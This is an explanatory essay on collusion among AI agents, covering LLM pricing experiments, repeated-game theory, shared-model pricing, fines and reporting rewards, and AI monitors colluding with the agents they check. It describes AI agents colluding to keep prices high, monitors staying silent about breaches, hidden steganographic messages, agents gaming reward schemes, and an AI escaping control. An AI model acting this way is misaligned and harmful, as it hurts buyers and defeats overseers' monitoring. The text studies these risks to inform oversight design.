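# Collusion and cooperation among AI agents in markets

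## Competition, collusion and cooperation: the basic terms

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal someone has given it. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. Firms have begun to use agents to set prices, bid in auctions and write software, and these agents increasingly deal with other AI agents. Agents that interact repeatedly can coordinate, and often their principals want them to. Collusion is coordination among agents that benefits them or their principals at the expense of a third party or an overseer who would not agree to it. An overseer is whoever checks an agent's conduct and can reward, correct or stop it, which may be the principal, the developer of the AI model, a platform or a regulator. Agents collude, for example, when they coordinate to keep prices high or to hide something from an overseer.

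Pricing agents can raise prices above the competitive level without anyone intending it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) simulated a market with two competing sellers, gave each seller its own agent, and told each agent in everyday English that its top priority was to maximise the user's profit in the long run. The instructions did not mention collusion or price wars, or reveal that the competitor was also a machine, and the agents could not message each other. In each of 300 rounds, an agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profit, and then chose a price. By the last 50 rounds, the agents were charging more than competition would have produced, and in some runs more than a single owner of both firms would have charged. The researchers first ran the experiment around the turn of 2024 with GPT-4, and they report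 that the finding holds with the much newer GPT-5.2.

Both agents ran on a large language model, a program that developers train first to predict the next chunk of text in a huge body of writing and then to give responses that people rate highly. A prompt is the text the model receives as input. In this experiment, it contained the instruction about profit, the cost of making the product, up to 100 rounds of market history, and notes the agent had written to itself in the previous round. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the notes served as its memory. The agent was also instructed to explain its reasoning before naming a price. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. It is useful evidence, since nobody can read a human manager's deliberations this way. But the model may not interpret its own sentences as a person would, so Fish and colleagues ran separate experiments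 to test this.

### What counts as a high price

A claim that prices are too high needs a benchmark. The market in the experiment is a Bertrand market, in which sellers set prices and buyers then decide what to buy. Fish and colleagues took it over from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, who had used it to study a simpler kind of pricing algorithm. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the sellers charge p1 and p2, the first seller's sales are

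units sold = 100 × e^((2 − p1)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p1)/0.25) + e^((2 − p2)/0.25) + 1)

In the formula, a seller loses sales when it raises its price and gains them when its rival does. The 1 at the end represents the option of buying from neither. The number 0.25 measures how different the two products seem to buyers. The closer it is to zero, the more readily buyers switch to the cheaper product.

The competitive price is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. Economists call this the one-shot Nash equilibrium. In this market it is about 1.47, and each seller earns about 22 a round. The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is about 1.93 and earns each of them about 34 a round. Any price held above the competitive price is called supracompetitive. The competitive price is still well above cost, because the products differ and some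 buyers will pay extra for the one they prefer.

When both sellers charge 1.93, each has a short-term incentive to undercut the other. If one cuts its price to 1.66, its profit for that round rises from about 34 to about 41, while the other's falls to about 20, less than it would have earned under ordinary competition. Breaking a collusive arrangement in this way is called a deviation. Whether a deviation is worthwhile depends on how the rival responds in later rounds and on the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much an agent values the next round's profit relative to this round's.

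To compare markets of different sizes, researchers put profits on a common scale:

profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit gain of 0 means the sellers earn what they would under competition, and 1 means they earn as much as a monopolist. Sellers who average 30 in the market above have a profit gain of about two-thirds. Profit gain measures how well the sellers do, which usually but not always indicates how much buyers lose. If both agents charged 2.30, so many customers would leave that the profit gain would be below 0.2, even though the remaining buyers would pay far more than the monopoly price. It therefore helps to look at prices and profits together.

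Some experiments use a Cournot market instead, in which sellers decide how much to produce and the price depends on total output, as with oil. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Two sellers who each maximise their own profit will produce 30 units apiece, sell at 40 and earn 900 each. If they both produce 22.5 units instead, the price rises to 55 and each earns 1,012.50. Collusion in a Cournot market therefore takes the form of producing less, and sellers can do it without discussing prices. When there are several goods, sellers can also divide them up. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models each specialised in part of the market, although they could not communicate directly.

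### High prices, tacit collusion and explicit collusion

Researchers disagree about whether high prices alone establish collusion. Calvano and colleagues think they don't, because collusion requires a scheme of reward and punishment that gives each seller a reason to keep its price up. They illustrate this with an older study by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, in which algorithms in a Cournot market cut their output below the competitive level, as colluding firms would. But they cut it even more when they had no memory or no concern for the future, so threats of punishment could not have been holding output down. The algorithms had probably just failed to learn how to maximise profit. A firm would soon replace such software, so a regulator has less reason to worry about it.

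Fish and colleagues adopt a broader definition, under which algorithmic collusion is any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without a human having designed them to. This has the advantage of starting from the harm: a customer who overpays is no better off because the seller's software was confused. I mean no slight to either camp's vocabulary by preferring the narrower test

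 when it comes to remedies: punishing a deviation less harshly, or hiding rivals' prices, can only undo high prices that depended on punishment in the first place.

Collusion can be explicit or tacit. In explicit collusion, sellers communicate to reach an agreement, such as a minimum price. In tacit collusion, they watch and react to each other without making an agreement. *AI and collusion* (2026), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), recounts an explicit case that the CMA dealt with in 2016. Two online sellers of posters agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's marketplace, then used pricing software to carry out the agreement.

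The CMA calls such conduct unambiguously illegal. It also warns firms against feeding confidential information into a pricing service they share with a rival, which can break the law even if the rivals never speak. It now offers leniency for this, meaning a reduced penalty for a cartel member who reports it. The law is less certain when each firm's AI system learns independently to keep prices up. The main British prohibition requires an agreement or a "concerted practice" between firms, although the CMA can sometimes use a market investigation to fix the problem without deciding whether any understanding was tacit or explicit.

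AI agents may also blur the distinction. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that agents' decisions can line up because of a common cause as well as through communication. For instance, two copies of the same model might choose the same high price because they had the same training. An investigator would find no messages between them, and might find little evidence that they had watched and reacted to each other.

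### Cooperation and collusion as one skill

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposes cooperative AI as a research programme on how AI can help people and machines improve their joint welfare. It organises the programme around four capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Its examples range from self-driving cars merging in heavy traffic to governments preparing for a pandemic. An agent would need much the same capabilities to hold a cartel together. It would have to predict its rivals, communicate its intentions, make its promises and threats believable, and perhaps help run a system for detecting cheating.

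Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, but it can harm those left out, which is why societies forbid students to share answers in an exam and firms to coordinate their prices. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge this harm but suggest that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to be good overall. They argue that cooperation benefits cooperators directly, while the harm to outsiders is a side effect; that gains in the ability to coerce others tend to cancel out when everyone has them; and that larger cooperative groups have historically done better than small parasitic ones. The argument is plausible for society as a whole but less reassuring for a market with two sellers and thousands of buyers, where the sellers will find it much easier to coordinate even if everybody has an equally capable agent.

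So the skill alone does not determine whether coordination is collusion. We also have to ask whom it harms and whether they would consent. But if two delivery firms' agents pool their vans and cut prices, a third firm loses business and would object, yet most people would call this healthy competition. One solution is to require that the agents break a rule, and Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) cite such a definition in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*. But this would exclude tacit price coordination wherever the law permits it, which is the case that worries economists. Idowu and colleagues list the boundary between beneficial cooperation and harmful collusion as an open problem, and warn that heavy penalties could discourage agents from legitimate teamwork.

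Hammond and colleagues distinguish collusion from two other problems that arise among groups of agents, miscoordination and conflict. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act together. In one of their experiments, two driving models had learned to pull over for emergency vehicles on opposite sides of the road, one following American practice and the other Indian. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the specialised training. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have left some better off and none worse off, as when fishing fleets exhaust a lake. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate and their cooperation is undesirable. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems improve, but they think more capable agents may make conflict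 and collusion worse.

The comparison also includes ordinary teamwork. The AI developer Anthropic directed swarms of agents to build a fantasy game together, using a shared forum and code repository. The agents were meant to coordinate. The table lists a case like this alongside some less welcome ones.

| Case | Who gains | Who bears the cost | Would they agree? | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
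| Agents divide up a coding task for the same principal | The principal | Nobody | No one has cause to object | Cooperation |
| Sellers' agents agree a price floor | The sellers | Buyers | No | Explicit collusion against buyers |
| Sellers' agents keep prices high by reacting to each other, without messages | The sellers | Buyers | No | Tacit collusion against buyers |
| An agent and its monitor agree to stay silent about a breach | The two agents | The overseer relying on the monitor | No | Collusion against the overseer |

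### Collusion against buyers and collusion against the overseer

A pricing agent that helps to keep prices high may be faithfully serving its principal, a firm that asked it for profit. Making the agent more obedient to the firm would not help customers, so the pressure to stop has to come from elsewhere, such as a regulator or the platform on which the firms sell. But a firm does not necessarily want profit at any legal risk. The CMA notes that British firms can be fined up to 10% of annual turnover for anti-competitive conduct. If a firm has told its agent to obey the law and the agent still fixes prices, the agent is not serving the firm faithfully.

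In the case of the silent monitor, collusion usually harms the principal, who has set one AI system to check another on the assumption that the two will not team up. Hammond and colleagues observe that many promising approaches to AI safety depend on this kind of lack of cooperation. A coalition, meaning a group of agents that coordinate for a shared benefit, could defeat the check while every report still looked normal. Its members might even hide messages in innocent-looking text, a technique known as steganography. The principal has every reason to intervene but may not know that the agents are colluding.

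Competing sellers are always tempted to undercut each other, which gives buyers some protection. Hammond and colleagues note that AI agents may instead have complementary interests and be "jointly misaligned", meaning that they share a goal their overseers do not want them to pursue. Such agents may have no incentive to stop cooperating with each other unless the overseer rewards an agent for reporting the collusion.

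However, agents can stay silent without having agreed to do so. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses an attack by a swarm of OpenAI agents that shared methods on a message board, and reports no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop the others. The agents may have agreed not to report each other, or nobody may have given them a reason or a way to do so.

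## Theory: when a price agreement between sellers holds

Whether two colluding sellers undercut each other depends on what they expect to happen afterwards. In the simplest theory, both charge the high price until one undercuts the other, and from the next round on both charge the competitive price forever. Economists call this a grim trigger strategy. The sellers need no contract or court to enforce the punishment, because once each expects the other to charge the competitive price, neither can gain by charging anything else.

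### The stability condition

Let C be a seller's profit per round while both collude, D its profit in the round when it deviates and the other does not, and N its profit under ordinary competition. With a discount factor of δ, a profit of 1 in the next round is worth δ now, a profit of 1 in the round after that is worth δ², and so on. A seller that sticks to the high price can therefore expect

C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ)

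A seller that deviates earns D once and N in every later round, which is worth

D + δN / (1 − δ)

Colluding is at least as good as deviating when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the condition

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

The top of the fraction is the one-off gain from cheating, and the bottom is how far the cheat's profit falls once the punishment begins. Collusion is easiest to sustain when cheating adds little profit and competition leaves sellers with much less. A fine on colluding firms would raise the threshold by lowering C, and a reward for reporting the other seller would raise it by increasing D.

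Suppose each seller's sales are 10 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price), and each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive price is 4, at which each seller sells 6 units and earns 18. The monopoly price is 5.50, at which each sells 4.5 units and earns 20.25. If one seller drops to 4 while the other stays at 5.50, it sells 7.5 units and earns 22.50. The threshold is (22.50 − 20.25) / (22.50 − 18) = 0.5, so the sellers can hold the monopoly price against this cut if they value next round's profit at least half as much as this round's.

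That calculation understates the gain from cheating, because 4 is not the cheating seller's most profitable price. Undercutting only to 4.375 earns it about 22.78 and raises the threshold discount factor to about 0.53. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use the same kind of demand to model AI pricing agents, but allow a deviating seller to choose only the competitive price, so their version of the formula gives 0.5 here. They also prove that the threshold rises with the price the sellers try to hold. In the example, a price of 4.75 requires a discount factor of only about 0.27, even if the cheating seller can choose its best undercut, so sellers too impatient to hold the monopoly price can still collude on a lower one.

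Firms that change prices frequently meet these thresholds easily. A firm that discounts future profit at 10% a year and changes its price daily has a discount factor of about 0.9997 per round. The discount factor can also represent the chance of another round, and in this case collusion is harder to sustain. If both sellers know which round is the last, neither has a reason to avoid undercutting the other in it. Since they will compete in the last round anyway, they have no reason to avoid undercutting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the agreement fails from the start.

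### More sellers, hidden prices and unequal patience

The effect of adding sellers is easiest to see when their products are identical. Suppose n sellers share a monopoly profit of M equally, so that each earns M/n. A seller that cuts its price slightly takes almost the whole market and earns nearly M. Competition then drives the price down to cost, and no one earns a profit. With these values, the formula gives a threshold of 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. Each additional seller reduces what the others earn by keeping to the agreement, but not what a seller can earn by breaking it. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), puts the number of competitors first in its list of relevant factors. The effect is weaker when products differ, because a price cut then attracts only some of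 the rivals' customers.

All of this assumes that sellers see each other's prices. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler argued that a cartel's central difficulty is secret price cutting, which members may have to infer from the customers they lose. Keppo and colleagues add this to the model by supposing that a seller notices its rival's deviation only with some probability, here called m. An unnoticed deviation goes unpunished, so the threshold becomes

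δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + m(C − N))

With the competitive price as the undercut, the threshold in the example is 1/(1 + m), where m is the probability that the rival notices. If the rival always notices, the threshold is 0.5 as before. If it notices half the time, the threshold is 0.67, and if it notices one time in ten, 0.91. Each seller's threshold therefore depends on how well the other seller can detect an undercut. An agent with poor data may be willing to collude, but its well-informed rival can cheat it with little risk.

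Sellers can also mistake weak demand for cheating. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Green and Porter studied cartels whose members cannot be sure whether the market price dropped because demand fell or because someone secretly expanded output. The sellers can still collude by agreeing to keep output low while the price stays above a trigger level, compete for several rounds if it falls below, and then return to low output. They have to fight these price wars even when they believe nobody cheated, because otherwise members could cheat without being punished. A price war is therefore not good evidence that a cartel has failed, or that there never was one.

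False alarms raise the threshold further because they make collusion less valuable. Suppose a deviation triggers punishment half the time, and punishment also has a 10% chance of starting in any round when nobody has deviated. Collusion would then break down after ten rounds on average even if everyone behaved, and cheating would only raise the risk of a breakdown from 10% to 50%. If the punishment is permanent, the threshold rises from 0.67 to about 0.77. Green and Porter's temporary price wars reduce the profit lost to each false alarm, but they also deter cheating less.

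Unequal patience matters because both sellers have to meet the condition. If one has a discount factor of 0.95 and the other 0.4, the patient one would hold the monopoly price of 5.50, but the impatient one would undercut it. The highest price they could both hold is about 5.12.

But the sellers need not charge the same price. If the impatient seller charges 5.25 and the patient one 5.50, the impatient seller earns 21.25 a round, so it has less to gain by cheating and its threshold falls to 0.32. The patient seller earns only 19.13 and its threshold rises to 0.71, which it can easily meet. Together they earn almost as much as a monopolist. Keppo and colleagues, who went on to test unlike sellers with language models, assume a single collusive price, and their result that unequal patience makes collusion harder depends partly on that assumption. The assumption may still be reasonable for agents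 that cannot exchange messages, since it is hard to see how else the patient seller would learn how much business it has to give up.

### The folk theorem

Meeting the condition makes lasting collusion possible but does not guarantee it. With a discount factor of 0.6, the sellers in the example can hold a price of 5.50, or any other price between 4 and 5.50, such as 4.20 or 5. They can also hold many pairs of unequal prices. Or they can compete in every round, since a seller that expects its rival to charge 4 regardless can do no better than to charge 4 itself.

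The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it, covers games that the same players repeat indefinitely. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, they can sustain almost any average payoffs that are possible in the game and leave each player better off than the worst the others could force on it. For each such outcome, there are punishments that would make deviating unprofitable. The theorem allows some outcomes that are worse for the sellers than ordinary competition, provided the punishment for deviating is worse still.

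The folk theorem therefore cannot predict a price. Sellers have to settle on one of the many equilibria in some other way, such as through a round number, a shared history or a conversation. Explicit collusion is useful to a cartel, even though tacit collusion is possible in principle, partly because the members can agree on which price to hold and what counts as cheating. AI agents with similar training might settle on the same price without discussing it.

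### Sellers who share one AI model

In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) work out what could happen when two sellers take their prices from the same AI model. Each seller charges either a high or a low price in each round. In one case they study, a seller's profits are as follows.

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges high | 3 | 1.5 |
| Seller charges low | 3.5 | 2 |

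The low price earns a seller 0.5 more whatever the rival does. Sellers who optimised one round at a time would therefore both choose it and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had chosen the high price.

In Cao and Hu's model, the sellers follow the AI's recommendations without optimising. The AI's propensity, θ, is the probability that it is in a high-price mode in a given round, and both sellers face the same mode. Its output fidelity, ρ, is the probability that a recommendation matches the mode. The AI draws each seller's recommendation separately, so at a fidelity of 0.85 it will sometimes recommend a high price to one seller and a low price to the other.

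The provider periodically retrains the AI on the sellers' results. If high-price recommendations have earned more on average than low-price ones, the propensity rises, and otherwise it falls. Suppose the propensity is 0.5. With a fidelity of 0.85, a seller told to charge the high price earns 2.62 on average, and a seller told to charge the low price earns 2.38. The high price looks better because a seller told to charge it usually faces a rival told to do the same. With a fidelity of 0.7, the sellers receive different recommendations more often. The high price then earns 2.37 and the low price 2.63, so retraining lowers the propensity.

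The critical fidelity lies between these values. If r measures how profitable high prices are, so that two high-price sellers earn 2r each and two low-price sellers earn 2, it is

ρc = [1 + √((2 − r)/r)] / 2

For the profits in the table, r is 1.5 and ρc is about 0.789. If fidelity is below ρc, the AI ends up recommending low prices wherever it starts. Above ρc, there are two stable outcomes, and which one the AI reaches depends on its starting propensity. At a fidelity of 0.85, an AI that starts below 0.154 drifts towards low prices, while one that starts above this settles at a propensity of about 0.846. The second AI still recommends low prices occasionally, so the pattern may be hard to detect. With perfect fidelity, the propensity rises to 1 from any starting point other than 0.

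Firms often reduce the randomness in a model's answers to make them reliable. Cao and Hu conclude that this could push prices up, because it raises fidelity. Infrequent retraining could also push prices up, because large batches of data contain less of the noise that might tip the AI towards low prices. In their simulations with a fidelity of 0.85 and a starting propensity of 0.5, 15% of runs ended with high prices when the AI retrained after every round, and all of them did when it retrained after every 64 rounds. Each setting had only 20 runs, but the trend agrees with their proof.

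The high-price outcome above fails the narrower test for collusion from the previous section, because nobody punishes a seller that undercuts. A seller earns about 2.74 a round in that outcome by following the AI, and would at first earn about 3.11 by ignoring it and always charging the low price. The outcome lasts only because neither seller tries this. Cao and Hu reply that overriding an automated system is costly, and that imperfect obedience can be treated as lower fidelity. But treating disobedience as lower fidelity assumes that it is random, whereas a seller looking for profit would deviate toward the low price.

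I would also want better evidence that providers retrain their models on sellers' profits.

Several of the data-sharing policies that Cao and Hu cite cover consumer accounts, and a firm's pricing software may run on different terms. They suggest that a provider could also learn from whether sellers keep using its recommendations, but this signal is much noisier than profit. Cao and Hu also make an assumption about the AI's starting propensity, which they expect to be fairly high in real models because business writing often describes the rewards of coordinated pricing. They cite an experiment by Robinson and Burden in which language models cooperated about 98% of the time when a game was framed as a real business situation, and 37% when the same rules applied to an imaginary world. This result is suggestive, but the rate of cooperation in one game does not measure θ.

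By June 2026, Cao and Hu had retitled their paper *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, replacing the first version's term "collusion" with "supracompetitive pricing". The revised abstract also stresses that using different AI providers, adding noise to recommendations or following them less closely all push the market back towards competition. Retraining is not the only reason to worry about shared models. In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025) model firms that tailor prices to individual customers, and find that consumers do worse as the firms' predictions become more correlated.

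### High prices without retaliation

Two sellers can also reach high prices with entirely different software. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) consider a seller whose algorithm keeps its regret low. Regret is how much more the seller would have earned by charging the best single price in every round, given the prices its rival actually charged. If a seller earned 30 over 100 rounds and would have earned 35 by always charging the best single price, 0.50, its regret is 5. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that regret per round shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the rival does.

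Swap regret is a more demanding measure of how much better the seller could have done by replacing each price it used with some other price, such as charging 0.55 every time it charged 0.60. Earlier work showed that if both sellers keep swap regret low, prices become competitive. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that outsiders can audit this property from data, which makes it attractive as a test for competitive behaviour.

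Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that one seller using a no-regret algorithm is not enough to guarantee competitive prices. In their main model, buyers always choose the cheaper seller, costs are zero, and the highest possible price is 1, which is also the monopoly price. Competition would drive the price close to zero. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, and the other draws its price at random from a fixed range each round, regardless of what the first does.

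Suppose the rival picks its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at a price of 0.50, so the learner will come to charge 0.50 nearly all the time and earn 0.25 a round. The rival undercuts it half the time, at an average price of 0.25, and earns 0.125 a round. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price, even though the rival sets its prices at random.

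The rival can do better by choosing the odds of each price carefully. Suppose the chance that its price exceeds p is about 0.37/p, for any p from 0.37 to 1. The learner then earns about 0.37 at any price in that range, and the rival can adjust the odds slightly to make the learner prefer a price near 1. The rival undercuts the learner most of the time and also earns about 0.37. Buyers pay about 74% of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found this figure by computation and have not proved it in general. They proved that both sellers earn a fixed share of monopoly profit whenever the rival does at least as well as it would by pricing uniformly at random, though the share in the proof is small.

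If the learner's algorithm also keeps swap regret low, neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching to any other algorithm. This directly challenges the view, held by Calvano and colleagues among others, that high prices come either from threats or from a failure to optimise, because here both sellers are optimising and neither has programmed a threat.

The learner arguably still punishes its rival. If the rival cut its prices, the learner would adapt by lowering its own, and the rival would end up earning less. This response results from learning, but it discourages undercutting much as a threat would. A regulator reading the learner's code would find only an ordinary method for improving profits, so a rule against retaliatory software would not catch it.

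The result also depends on the two sellers using different kinds of algorithm. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices become competitive in the simple model when both sellers use one of several common no-regret methods. This may take a very long time, however. With 20 possible prices, their bound on the number of rounds includes a factor of 20 to the power of 60. Prices could fall far sooner, but the proof does not guarantee it.

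### From equilibrium to behaviour

These results do not prove that real agents will reach the outcomes described. An equilibrium is a situation that nobody gains by leaving, but agents may never reach it. They usually do not know the demand formula, so they cannot calculate C, D or N, and an instruction to maximise profit "in the long run" does not specify a discount factor. Keppo and colleagues therefore treat their model as a benchmark for experiments and do not claim that it describes how a language model reasons.

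A grim trigger also requires a long memory. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment saw at most 100 rounds of market history, so an agent that kept no note of a deviation would eventually have no record of it and could end a punishment that was meant to be permanent. Agents may also keep prices high where the stability condition rules collusion out, because they have not learned to maximise profit. This probably happened in Waltman and Kaymak's study.

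## Theory: when an agent does better by cooperating with its overseer

Collusion usually costs buyers more than it earns the sellers. In the two-seller example, raising the price from 4 to 5.50 earns each seller an extra 2.25 per round, or 4.50 between them, while buyers lose 15.75. Buyers lose 13.50 of this by paying 1.50 more for each of the 9 units they still buy. They lose the other 2.25 because they no longer buy 3 units that were worth, in total, that much more to them than the old price.

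If buyers paid the sellers anything between 4.50 and 15.75 a round to charge 4, both sides would be better off than under collusion. With a payment of 8, for example, the sellers would gain 3.50 and the buyers 7.75. A payment that benefits both sides exists whenever an overseer loses more from collusion than the colluding agents gain.

In markets such bargains often fail. Somebody has to negotiate the terms, collect the money and check the price, and if this costs more than 11.25 a round, there is no gain left to share. Buyers are also numerous and dispersed. If 1,000 of them bear the loss equally, each loses less than 0.02 a round and would rather leave the payment to the other 999. An offer to pay sellers for competing also gives them a reason to threaten collusion. Two sellers who would never have managed to collude can claim they are about to, and buyers, who don't know how patient the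 sellers are, can't easily tell whether the threat is real. Buyers could end up paying for a competitive price they would have got anyway.

### Fines and rewards for reporting

A regulator can instead make collusion less profitable. Let f be the expected fine per colluding round, meaning the size of the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator imposes it. The fine reduces a colluding seller's profit from 20.25 to 20.25 − f, and the condition for stable collusion becomes

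δ ≥ (2.25 + f) / 4.5

An expected fine of 1 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.72. An expected fine of 2.25 raises it to 1 and ends collusion, because the fine equals the seller's entire gain from colluding. These numbers are illustrative and will differ in real markets.

The actual fine has to be much larger than the expected one, since regulators miss collusion in most rounds. If the chance of a fine is 2% per round, an expected fine of 2.25 requires an actual fine of 112.50, or fifty rounds of extra profit. A colluding seller in the example takes in 24.75 a round, so the maximum British fine, 10% of annual turnover, would recover about 13 months of its extra profit. A cartel that expected to go unnoticed for several years would still profit, unless its customers also won damages.

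The design of the fine matters as well as its size. The formula assumes that a seller is not fined in the round when it undercuts. If the regulator fined it in that round too, an expected fine of 1 would raise the threshold only to 0.64. A flat fine also deters mild collusion more than severe collusion. With f at 1, colluding is not worthwhile at any price below about 4.38, but it still is at 5.50.

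An overseer can also go further than leniency and pay a one-off reward, R, to a seller that breaks ranks and reports the other. This adds R to the profit from deviating, so the condition becomes

δ ≥ (2.25 + R) / (4.5 + R)

A reward of 4.50 raises the threshold to 0.75. But no finite reward raises it to 1, so rewards alone can't stop fully patient agents. A patient agent compares a single payment with a long stream of future profits. If its discount factor is 0.9, it will take any reward above 18, but at 0.99 the reward must exceed about 220. The daily-pricing firm from the previous section would need about 8,600, more than ten years of its extra profit. Fines work better against patient agents because the risk of a fine recurs in every round. Combining an expected fine of 1 with a reward of 4.50 gives a threshold of 0.86.

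Rewards might lead an agent that has never colluded to accuse its rival of proposing a cartel. Two agents might also stage a cartel by colluding for a single round, having one report the other, and splitting the proceeds. Together they gain 4.50 from the high price and R from the overseer, and lose whatever fine the second agent pays. Unless that fine exceeds R + 4.50, they can repeat the scheme for as long as the overseer keeps paying.

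In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers paying AI systems to report collusion and suggests looking for reports that yield evidence the overseer can verify independently. That would weed out invented cartels but not staged ones, because the evidence for those is genuine.

### From two sellers to any coalition

The members of any coalition face a similar choice. Each expects a share of the gains, but has to spend something on secrecy and on keeping the other members in line, and runs some risk of exposure. An agent does better by cooperating with its overseer if

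overseer's offer > share of gains − cost of secrecy − cost of enforcement − (chance of exposure × loss from exposure)

Suppose ten agents can gain 100 by colluding and share it equally. Each spends 2 on secrecy and 1 on enforcement, and has a 20% chance of being exposed and losing 15. Each agent's expected gain is then 10 − 2 − 1 − 3 = 4, so an offer of 5 for reporting is better. If a single report exposes the whole scheme, the overseer needs to persuade only one agent. To match the offer for all ten members, the coalition would need 50, but it has only 40 after its costs.

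The overseer loses this advantage when the agents all want the same outcome. Ten agents who split 100 get 10 each. But if each agent values the scheme's success itself at 100, as agents with a shared goal might, then membership is worth 94 to each of them, and the overseer has to offer more than that.

Inspection may only slightly raise an agent's chance of being caught. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that needs only five bad actions to escape its developer's control. If the overseer checks one action in a thousand, the system would go undetected 99.5% of the time.

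Larger coalitions have more members who might report them. If each member independently has a 1% chance of reporting, the probability that nobody reports is 0.90 with 10 members, 0.37 with 100, and less than 0.01 with 500. However, identical copies of an AI model may not decide independently. In the extreme case, either all of them report or none does, and the probability that nobody reports is 0.99 regardless of their number. This might help explain why the OpenAI agents mentioned earlier stayed silent.

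### When the supervisor joins the coalition

Overseers often rely on one agent to watch another, an arrangement economists studied among people long before anyone applied it to AI. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), the working paper behind an influential 1986 article, models a principal, a supervisor and an agent who does the work. Its examples include a government department overseeing a defence contractor and a maître d'hôtel overseeing a waiter.

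In one of them, a worker makes parts and an engineer inspects a sample for faults. The principal can't judge the parts and relies on the engineer's report. If the worker and the engineer can't make secret payments to each other, the principal can pay the engineer a fixed wage, which leaves no reason to lie, and cut the worker's pay when the report is bad. But if the worker can pay the engineer in secret, they both do better if the engineer reports no faults and they share the money. The reports are then worthless, and the principal gains nothing by employing an engineer.

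Tirole presents this as an extreme case. A principal who can observe something related to quality, such as later complaints, can tie the supervisor's pay to it and make the supervisor care about the truth. He also notes that the hidden payments in real organisations are mostly favours rather than money. Favours are easier to exchange in long relationships, and he thinks this is one reason organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. An overseer could likewise rotate the AI systems that monitor an agent. But if the replacement is another copy of the same model, it will probably respond to the agent as its predecessor did.

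The principal can also outbid the worker. If a bad report would cost the worker 10, the worker will pay up to 10 to prevent it, so a reward of 10 for each bad report should keep the engineer honest. A smaller reward is enough if secret payments are risky or awkward to make. *A Theory of Supervision with Endogenous Transaction Costs* relates the cost of these side deals to the amount at stake, the accuracy of the supervision and the supervisor's dislike of risk. As with sellers, though, rewarding bad reports also gives the engineer a reason to invent them.

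*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds the possibility that the agent pays the supervisor not to look at all. A supervisor who never looked has not told a lie that anyone could later disprove. One defence for AI monitors, from Carlsmith's list of anti-collusion measures, is to plant bad outputs among the real ones and see whether the monitor flags them. This should catch both a monitor that lies and one that isn't looking, provided the monitor can't tell the planted outputs from the real ones.

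Agents also find it hard to agree on a side deal when they don't know each other's private information. A contractor who wants to rig a bid, for instance, may not know a rival's true costs and may suspect the rival of exaggerating them. Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, study how a principal can exploit this. According to Che and Kim's summary of the result, the principal can prevent collusion at no cost if the agents' private information is uncorrelated.

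The result is less favourable when the agents' information is correlated. The principal would then like to check each agent's report against the other's, but collusion makes this check unreliable. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) shows, for public goods, that the principal must in this case give up some efficiency to prevent collusion. Two copies of one AI model given similar inputs are therefore an unfavourable case. They may be even worse than the theory allows for, since each might work out what the other knows.

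### Giving the agent a reason to ask

An agent might also invite oversight if its own rewards gave it reason to. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model an AI agent and a human responding to an action proposed by an existing AI system. The agent chooses whether to play (go ahead with the action) or ask, and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Overman and Bayati deliberately give the human no way to override an agent that plays, to isolate what would make an agent defer by choice.

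Their main theorem has two conditions. The first is that the interaction is a Markov potential game, in which a single quantity, the potential, tracks both players' incentives. Whenever one player changes its behaviour, its own expected reward changes by exactly as much as the potential does. This means that

agent's value = potential + a term that depends only on the human's behaviour

human's value = potential + a term that depends only on the agent's behaviour

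The second condition, called the ask-burden assumption, is that the last term does not fall when the agent plays instead of asking, which means the human gets no benefit from the interruption itself.

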